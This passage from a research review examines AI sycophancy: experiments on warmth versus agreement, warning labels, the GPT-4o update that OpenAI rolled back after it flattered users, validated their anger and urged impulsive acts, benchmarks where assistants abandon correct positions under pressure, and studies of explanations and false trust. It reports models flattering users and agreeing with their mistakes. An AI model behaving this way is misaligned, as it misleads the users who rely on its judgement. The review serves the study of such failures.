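|---|---|---|
| Disapproves | 0 | +0.41 |
| Takes the user's side | +0.61 | +0.39 |

Warmth raised moral trust even when the reply told people they were in the wrong. Endorsement also raised moral trust, but only when the reply was in the machine-like style. Warm replies that endorsed people earned no more moral trust than warm replies that disapproved. Warmth had no detectable effect on performance trust, on how far people felt they were in the right, or on their willingness to repair the conflict.

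The top right-hand figure is the closest these experiments come to measuring the effect of kindness without agreement. It is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.78, and it comes from imagined disputes. Friendliness is also different from acknowledgement. A chatbot can write "Hey there" without acknowledging anything about the user, and it can acknowledge her circumstances in a dry sentence.

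### Warning people about validation

In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants told it was an AI trusted the writer less, by 1.09 points for moral trust and 0.56 for performance trust. But the reply's verdict influenced both groups' views of the dispute about as much.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tried stronger labels. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took the user's side, with either no label or a banner shown throughout the chat. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being. The table compares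 the second and third banners with no label, in standard deviations.

| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not reliable) | −0.09 (not reliable) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not reliable) | −0.01 (not reliable) |

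The labels also made no reliable difference to how understood, validated and cared for people felt, even though they warned that the chatbot might validate users regardless of what they had done. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through these feelings, which a warning does not affect.

The title's claim that labels do not change the chatbot's influence is a little too strong. The researchers had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Neither warning meets that standard for participants' sense of being in the right, where the intervals include improvements of up to 0.19 with the first warning and 0.20 with the second. The estimated drop in that sense is also nearly as large as the reliable drop in perceived objectivity, so the labels may have had a small effect on both.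 The result for repairing the conflict is firmer, at least for the stronger warning, where the interval rules out any improvement above 0.09.

### When more validation lowers trust

Cheng and colleagues compared two opposed verdicts. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, looked at the range between and beyond them. They collected 501 usable responses to a questionnaire about personal conflicts and 502 to one about conflicts at work. Participants read AI replies at five levels:

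- **Critical:** the reply questions or challenges the user's view.
- **Neutral:** it is impersonal and takes neither side.
- **Affirmative:** it is polite and mildly warm, and supports the user to a limited extent.
- **Sycophantic:** it praises the user and takes her side.
- **Hyper-sycophantic:** it flatters her and endorses her view completely.

Trust was higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. Ratings of the AI's competence followed the same pattern. Perceived warmth generally peaked at the affirmative level, except in personal relationship conflicts, where it rose again for the most extravagant replies. People may take even excessive praise as moral support when someone close has hurt them.

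This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results if their disapproving chatbot falls at the critical end of the scale and their approving one near the middle. Participants in the questionnaire also rated several replies, which may have made the fawning ones easier to spot than in the live chats, where each person talked to only one chatbot.

The affirmative replies are the closest of the five to an acknowledgement, but they did not consistently lead to more trust than neutral ones. They also combined a warmer tone with some support for the user's view, so even a clear difference in trust would not have shown which of the two caused it.

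Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) divided sycophancy by kind instead of degree in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. Participants read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers used these ratings to build an eight-item scale with three parts. The table shows how each part correlated with trust and perceived empathy in samples of 291 and 295 people.

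| Part of the scale | Typical item | Correlation with trust | Correlation with perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | −.01 and .02 | .34 and .34 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | −.26 and −.34 | .09 and −.06 |
| Excitement | Appeared excited to engage | .24 and .25 | .45 and .45 |

Readers thought that agreeable chatbots were more empathetic, but trusted them no more than other chatbots. They distrusted the ones that seemed fawning. These are correlations between ratings by the same people, so a reader who disliked a chatbot for some other reason could have rated it as both fawning and untrustworthy. The readers were also judging other people's conversations, and flattery may be easier to notice when it is meant for someone else.

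A near-zero correlation between agreement and trust could also result from two opposite effects cancelling out. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separately varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral and whether it adapted its stance to the user or kept its own. Adapting lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when the chatbot was neutral.

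In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, endorsement raised moral trust ratings when the reply was machine-like but not when it was warm. Agreement seems to raise trust most when nothing else in the reply suggests an attempt to please. Skarlicki and colleagues found a comparable result in their ultimatum game, where an apology before a low offer made people suspicious. If this pattern is real, training an assistant to stop gushing without changing its habit of agreeing could make its sycophancy more convincing.

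### Warmth, personal details and checking

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured whether people follow an assistant's advice, which trust ratings do not show. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each of the 199 participants three right answers and three wrong ones. They could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. For half of them, the chatbot gave the same answers but added "Amazing question!", emojis and a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

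Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a chatbot's wrong answer (a log-odds coefficient of 0.72, p = .030). The researchers emphasise this as a risk of overreliance. But the estimate for right answers was almost the same, at 0.66, and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. That would fit the lack of a reliable effect on their accuracy, since the chatbot was right half the time and agreeing with it would help as often as it hurt.

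Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked. That depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The researchers measured trust in chatbots as a general attitude, so the experiment does not show whether participants came to trust the warm one more. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so the contrast was modest.

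*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports the same team's second experiment, which included something closer to an acknowledgement. The 407 participants read about a fictional city's plan to build flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. It made the same arguments to everyone but varied its manner in two ways. A warm version added praise and emojis. A personalised version said "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the participant's occupation, studies or hobby, and then used analogies from that field.

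The personalised opening shows that the assistant has registered something about the user, but it does not express agreement with her decision, which the researchers kept from the assistant. Neither personalisation nor warmth detectably changed users' trust or their decision about the budget. In every version, 54 to 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

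The two cues did affect how much the assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts. Warmth alone reduced the assistant's effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and so did personalisation alone. With both cues, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have shown people that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and that personal references may have seemed out of place in a neutral tone, but they did not test either explanation.

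A null result from this experiment does not rule out an effect of acknowledgement elsewhere. Someone's being a nurse or liking fishing has little to do with a flood budget, and that person had not asked the assistant to consider it. The grant applicant, by contrast, described her flooded sensors because she thought they should affect the decision, so mentioning them would respond to a point she had tried to make.

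### The missing comparison

None of these experiments establishes that acknowledgement without agreement raises trust or reliance. The strongest evidence about feeling heard comes from comparing AI messages with human ones, which differ in much more than acknowledgement, and feeling heard is not the same as trusting the adviser. The evidence on trust is one imprecise estimate of the effect of a friendly style. In one experiment on reliance, praise and emojis increased agreement with wrong answers, but in another, similar cues made no detectable difference to a decision.

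A direct test would give everyone the same advice and vary only whether the assistant first acknowledged what the user had written. For the grant applicant, that means comparing the bare refusal with the refusal that mentions her sensors, and the letter that gives only a reason with the letter that gives a reason and mentions the sensors. The test would also independently vary whether the assistant agreed with the user, to find out whether acknowledgement works only when people mistake it for agreement. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, because if acknowledgement made people follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, their added reliance would not depend on whether the advice was accurate.

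Such a study would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues aimed for 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. By the same standard, the study would need about 1,400 people in each of its four groups to detect whether the effect of acknowledgement differs by that much between agreeing and disagreeing replies.

The researchers would also need to ask participants what they thought the acknowledgement meant. Participants might read "I can see how much work you put into this" as courtesy, as praise, or as an assurance that the AI took the work into account. Only the last reading is a belief about uptake, which the researchers could check with a counterfactual edit.

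## How assistants themselves acknowledge and agree

In most of the experiments on validation, researchers told the chatbot whether to side with the user. In ordinary use, an assistant's habits come from training, and its developer may discover them only after release, as happened with an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### The GPT-4o update

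OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was too eager to please. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

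OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

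OpenAI did not test the model for sycophancy before release. Its other behaviour tests generally had good results, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users and released it, which it later described as "the wrong call". The user trials were a poor check for sycophancy because thumbs ratings were among their measures, and a model trained to win thumbs-up will tend to do well in a trial that counts them.

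These accounts are OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. Neither gives figures or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so they don't show how much of the change came from that data. OpenAI also suspected the model's memory of earlier conversations, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

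### What users said on Reddit

Users kept discussing ChatGPT's sycophancy after the withdrawal. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. They estimate that users expressed negative feelings about sycophancy in 9.46 per cent of the discussions and positive feelings in 9.96 per cent. Only 1.29 per cent included complaints that it had damaged trust.

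Many of the favourable comments came from people who were isolated or in distress and found the chatbot's validation comforting. People who complained about trust often doubted the value of its agreement. One user pointed out that ChatGPT gave way whenever they pushed back, even though they were not always right. Others tested it by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad, asking the same question with a different slant, or pretending to be somebody else. These tests are rough counterfactual edits, and they can expose empty agreement without access to the model's internals.

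These percentages are weak evidence about users in general. Noshin and colleagues chose this forum partly because it had more posts about sycophancy than other AI forums, and they searched it with 73 words related to the subject. The posts about flattery come from people who noticed it. Someone who believed the flattery would have no reason to complain, so a low share of complaints about trust is compatible with a great deal of misplaced trust. The researchers also estimated the shares by matching words against lists, which can't reliably distinguish cheerful words about the flattery from cheerful words about something else.

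### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI says its *Model Spec* (2025) explicitly discourages sycophancy and includes honesty and transparency among its principles. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be very helpful but also honest, considerate and concerned about the wider world.

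OpenAI and Anthropic describe the relation between kindness and candour a little differently. OpenAI said in its first account of the GPT-4o update that it had designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. Anthropic's Amanda Askell treats candour as part of kindness. She told Axios, in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), that saying something hard to hear, without being harsh, is a way of showing care for someone.

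A rule about honesty should also cover the reasons an assistant gives and what it tells users about its own process. The foundation's assistant would break such a rule if it gave the grant applicant a false reason or claimed to have considered a note it had never used.

Written rules are weak evidence of behaviour, though. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests the company published in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the document.

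### Scoring acknowledgement and agreement separately

Outside researchers measure sycophancy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test conversations and a method for scoring the replies. Early benchmarks mostly checked whether a model would abandon a correct answer. ELEPHANT, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2026, extended the idea to personal advice. Three of its scores record whether a reply validates the user's feelings, whether it hedges, and whether it accepts the user's framing of the problem. A reply with more of these features counts as more sycophantic.

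By that method, an assistant loses a point for telling the grant applicant that it is sorry about her sensors. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) objects that this confuses empathy with giving in. Its benchmark gives each conversation separate scores for whether the assistant's judgements follow the evidence and whether it accurately and respectfully acknowledges what the user has shared.

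Their running example is a team lead whose colleague has missed a deadline. The team lead is frustrated, suspects that the colleague did it on purpose, and wants help drafting a complaint. So far there is no evidence of intent, which leaves four kinds of reply:

| | Acknowledges the frustration | Ignores the frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Says that intent is unproven | Passes on both axes | Accurate but cold |
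| Agrees that it was deliberate | Sympathetic but sycophantic | Fails on both axes |

An acknowledgement can also fail by being wrong. The assistant should not call the team lead "traumatized" when the only feeling mentioned was frustration, and it should let the team lead decide whether to send the complaint.

Suppose the team lead now writes, "I need you to take my side." The evidence hasn't changed, so the assistant should keep its view. If the team lead instead shares a verified message in which the colleague admits to withholding work to make the team late, the assistant should change its mind, because a fair hearing is meant to allow for new evidence.

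Some other benchmarks would score the two changes alike. SYCON Bench, for instance, counts how often a model switches sides under pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its method to 55 of their own conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence. The method recorded a switch in 25, and their own grader found nothing wrong with 14 of those.

They also tested whether ELEPHANT's scores distinguish balanced replies from flattering ones. For each of 50 requests for advice, they had a model write one reply of each kind, both with the same sympathetic opening. In one case, a parent would not let the grandparents hold a newborn because they had refused flu shots, but made allowances for relatives who had tried to get vaccinated. The balanced reply said that the precaution was reasonable and should apply to everyone equally. The flattering one called the parent "incredible" and the grandparents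 selfish. ELEPHANT's validation score flagged all 50 balanced replies and 48 of the flattering ones. The FIGS grader also flagged 48 flattering replies, but none of the balanced ones.

That contrast was easy because the flattering replies were so lavish. ELEPHANT's framing score also did fairly well, flagging 10 per cent of the balanced replies and 88 per cent of the flattering ones. But when the researchers varied the style of the sound replies, it flagged at least 70 per cent of them in every style.

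Finally, they had the model write 200 replies with no sympathy. ELEPHANT's validation score flagged only 2.5 per cent of them, a nearly ideal result by that measure, but 56.5 per cent failed on the FIGS acknowledgement axis. One user, whose family was grieving a sudden death, had come across affectionate emails that pointed to an affair. The reply opened by ordering the user to stop reading private correspondence and never mentioned the death. A developer who trained a model only to lower its ELEPHANT scores could end up with an assistant that replies this way.

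### How eight assistants did

The full benchmark has 500 scenarios, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for acknowledgement. A language model plays the user for five messages, following a plan but reacting to what the assistant writes. A second model grades the whole conversation. To check that an acknowledgement is more than superficial, it ignores the warm words and checks whether the rest of the reply still addresses this particular user.

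Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight assistants. With ordinary instructions, most were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Sycophancy failures ranged from 26.2 per cent of scenarios for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight failed in about half or more. The most common fault was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure. All eight updated their positions when the user brought good evidence. About 94 per cent of the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss nearly all of them.

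The researchers then instructed the assistants to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight, to 7.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But all eight also got worse at acknowledging users, five of them by more than chance would explain:

| Acknowledgement failures | Ordinary instructions | Told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
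| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

The instructions asked for a neutral tone, which probably explains part of the decline in acknowledgement. But acknowledgement still declined in two of four assistants under an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four assistants with a third set of instructions, which asked for accuracy with proportionate warmth and told the assistant to recognise what the user had disclosed. Sycophancy failures fell from 64.4 to 24.9 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 55.1 to 28.2 for GLM 5.3, from 42.3 to 18.7 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 27.4 to 8.2 for GPT-6 Astra. None of the four failed more than two of the 110 acknowledgement scenarios. At least on this test, an assistant can become much less sycophantic without turning cold.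 The researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so other tests might show a smaller improvement. The accuracy-first instructions reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more than these did.

The failure rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and preferred the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This made the test harder for all eight assistants tested, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was affected most.

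The results also depend on the grader. Its scores agreed only moderately with human labels, about as well as the human labellers agreed with each other. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older benchmark, SycEval, they gave the same 400 exchanges to two grading models. One flagged 93 as sycophantic and the other flagged 40.

A grader that reads only the conversation also can't check an assistant's claims about its own process, so the foundation's letter could pass on both axes even if the screening never used the applicant's note.

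### Comfort without endorsement

*FIGS* compares assistants under pressure. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked at first replies to people in distress, and at how an assistant's role affects them. They took 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 reply to each post three times. It replied once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies for three kinds of behaviour:

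- **Soothing:** telling the user that their feelings make sense, calming them or affirming their worth.
- **Reframing:** offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction or gently questioning the user's moral judgement.
- **Endorsing:** agreeing with the user about what happened or who was to blame, or intensifying the emotion.

The table shows how each role changed the replies compared with no special instructions, in standard deviations.

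| | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Playing a friend or a therapist made the model more comforting, but only the friend role made it more inclined to accept the user's story. Across all the replies, comforting the user and endorsing their story were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .04. The share of replies that agreed with the user's interpretation of events was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist, but the friend's language was not reliably more heated.

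Endorsement is not always a fault, since some of these people had probably been treated badly. Chi and colleagues did not try to establish who was right, so their figures are not rates of sycophancy.

Each kind of soothing appeared in 80 to 93 per cent of the replies. Smaller and older models also tend to recommend validation far more often than people give it. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave models English and Japanese conversations and asked whether the next reply should validate the speaker's feelings. Its figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B answered yes for about 90 per cent of the turns and GPT-4.1 nano for about 69 per cent, while about 36 per cent of the human replies in the same conversations were validating.

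Chi and colleagues also checked whether ordinary readers notice endorsement. They showed 94 American adults a set of posts and replies without mentioning that an AI had written the replies. By majority vote, the readers caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked (60 per cent, with a margin of error from 42 to 75). The readers caught 67 per cent of the reframing, so endorsement was not clearly harder to spot. The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement, so some of the missed cases may have been ambiguous.

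The readers found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. If hired raters respond in the same way, their ratings would do little to steer training toward either style. But raters judge replies to other people's troubles, while the person who clicks thumbs-up has usually just described their own. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people preferred the chatbot that took their side. That difference may be part of why user feedback is a riskier training signal than outsiders' opinions.

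### Agreement and praise inside the model

A model's replies can show that two behaviours sometimes occur separately, but not whether the model produces them in different ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examined this inside several open models, using simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models had been shown to answer correctly. It distinguished three behaviours. *Sycophantic agreement* is agreeing with a user's wrong answer, such as 5 for 18 − 12. *Genuine agreement* is agreeing with a correct answer, such as 6. *Sycophantic praise* is flattering the user, for example with "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

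A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. To find the direction that corresponds to a behaviour, the researchers averaged these lists over examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it:

w = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it),

where h is the model's state. They compared two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers of the model Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though the two moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

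A direction could exist without affecting what the model writes, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also *steered* the models, adding a multiple of w to the model's state while it was working to see how the reply changed. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, first for the steered behaviour and then for whichever of the other two changed more.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B: target | Qwen3-30B: side effect | Llama-3.1-8B: target | Llama-3.1-8B: side effect |
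|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering one behaviour mostly did not change the others. A developer might therefore stop a model from flattering people and find that it still accepts their mistakes. But it may also be possible to reduce false agreement without making the model argue with users who are right. The main tests did not show this directly, because the models almost never agreed with false claims to begin with, and the researchers steered them to do so more often.

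The separation between the two kinds of agreement may also have a simpler explanation. By definition, they differ only in whether the user's claim is true, and the models knew the answers, so the direction for sycophantic agreement may partly represent the model's knowledge that the claim is false. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty. Steering was still selective, but less so, on harder questions about common misconceptions, where the researchers did not check what the model knew.

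They did not look for an acknowledgement direction. Praise is the nearest of their three behaviours, but telling someone that she is brilliant is very different from recognising that a flood destroyed her sensors. The evidence that acknowledgement and agreement can occur one without the other therefore comes from the replies that Pulipaka and Chi and their colleagues scored, and nobody has yet shown that the two are separate inside a model.

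### What happens when developers train for warmth

Steering changes only one direction in a model, whereas ordinary training can change everything at once. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained several language models to write more warmly. The models then made more factual errors and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users sounded sad.

Training on ratings can increase agreement along with warmth, even if nobody rewards agreement. Suppose that half of a model's replies to mistaken users are warm. The model accepts the mistake in 60 per cent of the warm replies and 30 per cent of the cold ones, so it accepts 45 per cent of mistakes overall. Raters then reward only warmth, and training raises the share of warm replies to 90 per cent. If warm and cold replies otherwise stay the same, the model now accepts 57 per cent of mistakes. This example illustrates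 the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues.

A developer could try to break the link by rewarding accuracy and acknowledgement separately, but Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using the FIGS grader for this. A model trained on the grader's scores would learn to match how one program applies ten rules, and its scores could keep rising after its treatment of users had stopped improving.

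## Experiments on explanations shown with right and wrong answers

Users, like programs that grade replies, can reward the wrong things, because they may like an explanation whether or not the answer it supports is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans obscure factual questions and a chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each reply justified its answer. When the replies cited no sources, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones.

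Ratings of trust may also fail to reflect changes in what people do. In Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues' *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), 218 German speakers judged six applicants for an office job from their CVs, with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the scores were 40 per cent too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how each qualification had affected the score. The researchers put mistakes in the charts for the low scores, such as counting fluent English against an applicant, hoping to help people notice that something was wrong.

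Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the low scores than people who didn't. The charts made no detectable difference when the scores were accurate. This result comes from an exploratory analysis. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better but reported nearly identical trust in it, so measuring only trust would have shown no effect.

### Two rates instead of one rating

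A better test has people accept or reject answers, some of which are wrong, and records two rates. Let C be the share of correct answers that people accept and W the share of wrong answers that they accept. An explanation that only persuades raises both. An explanation that helps people discriminate widens the gap between them. If half of the answers are wrong, the share of judgements that people get right is

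accuracy = 50% + (C − W) / 2,

so someone who accepts everything scores 50 per cent, and so does someone who rejects everything.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a different measure, *false trust*, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

false trust = W / (W + C).

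False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Suppose an explanation raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers (W) from 50 to 60 per cent and the rate for correct answers (C) from 50 to 80 per cent. False trust then falls from 50 to 43 per cent.

Some tests also measure what users do once they suspect a mistake. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) had people mark the step where they thought a model's reasoning went wrong, and counted how often their feedback led to a correct answer.

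### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates and showed them hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

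About 25 people saw only the answers. A second group of that size also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that developers increasingly present such reasoning to users as an explanation, although that was not its original purpose. A fourth group read a one-sided explanation by a second model, which the researchers had told to explain why R1's answer was correct. The last group read a two-sided explanation, in which the second model argued for and against the answer.

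| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (C) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | Gap, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

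In Palod and colleagues' figures, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The reasoning trace widened it as much as the two-sided explanation did. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted many more of the right ones. False trust was highest when people saw only the answer. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

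In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge the high false trust in bare answers and suggest that participants knew too little to tell from the answer alone whether it was right. But the other groups knew just as little, so if this is correct, the explanations must have helped them judge the answers.

The one-sided explanation comes closest to the researchers' description because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But it raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points.

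All of these differences are uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The gap was about 15 points wider with the trace than with the bare answer, but the standard error is about 10 points, even before accounting for each person making several judgements. The paper's regressions cannot resolve this uncertainty, because they compare every group with the two-sided one and never test whether a trace, a summary or a one-sided explanation is better or worse than no explanation.

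In the regressions, people who read two-sided explanations judged answers more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = .032), and were less likely to accept wrong answers than people who read one-sided explanations (p = .017). But the paper's simpler comparisons of the same groups give intervals that include zero. For accuracy, the estimated advantage over seeing only the answer is 7.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.6 to 17.0. In the regressions, accuracy was also practically the same with two-sided explanations as with traces.

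People who read two-sided explanations accepted 57.3 per cent of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, while acceptance rose to 64.5 per cent with the trace and 66.0 per cent with the one-sided explanation. The better results with two-sided explanations therefore came from accepting different answers rather than more. The arguments against an answer may have helped by identifying real errors, or just by reminding people that errors were possible. In the paper's printed example, the answer is right and the objections are mostly generic, such as the possibility of misapplying a symmetry rule.

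The best kind of explanation may also depend on what the reader knows. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they thought they knew the solution, they did best with no explanation, judging 80 per cent of the answers correctly. When they thought they could solve it given time, they did best with two-sided explanations, at 64 per cent. When they said they could not solve it, they did best with the trace, at 58.9 per cent, followed by the summary at 57.0, the two-sided explanation at 56.7 and the bare answer at 46.7. Each of these groups contains few judgements, so the order could easily change in a larger study.

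### The explanation that seemed most revealing

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations, 72 per cent of the two-sided ones, 64 per cent of the summaries and 57 per cent of the traces.

The one-sided explanations had the least basis for describing how R1 reached its answer, because a different model wrote them using only the problem and the answer. R1 wrote the trace itself, though the trace may not reflect the process that produced the answer. People's sense of understanding how an AI works therefore measures how plausible an explanation is, and is weak evidence of whether it is faithful.

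Many people take an AI's explanations as accounts of its process. Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people as they used ChatGPT, and nine thought its explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. The three who strongly disagreed all knew a lot about language models.

Confusion may have helped people judge the answers. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Traces that led to wrong answers may have been harder to follow, giving readers a reason to doubt those answers. If so, making a trace easier to follow could remove a useful warning. That might be why the summary produced a smaller gap than the full trace, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

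### When the user knows more than the AI

In these experiments, people had little information that the AI lacked. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied what happens when people do have such information. The researchers had 752 people play hiring managers and decide which of 40 candidates to hire, paying them a small amount for each decision that matched a hidden formula. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality, which counted more in the formula than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

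Participants made their own choice about each candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. The first group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The second saw a brief version of its reasoning, and the third saw a longer version that reached the recommendation in three different ways. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
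|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People relied less on the AI when they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning still agreed with it about 4 points more often than those who did not. The length of the reasoning did not detectably affect agreement. The extra information also improved people's accuracy less when they saw the AI's reasoning, and Chen, Gao and Liang infer that the reasoning led people to neglect what they knew.

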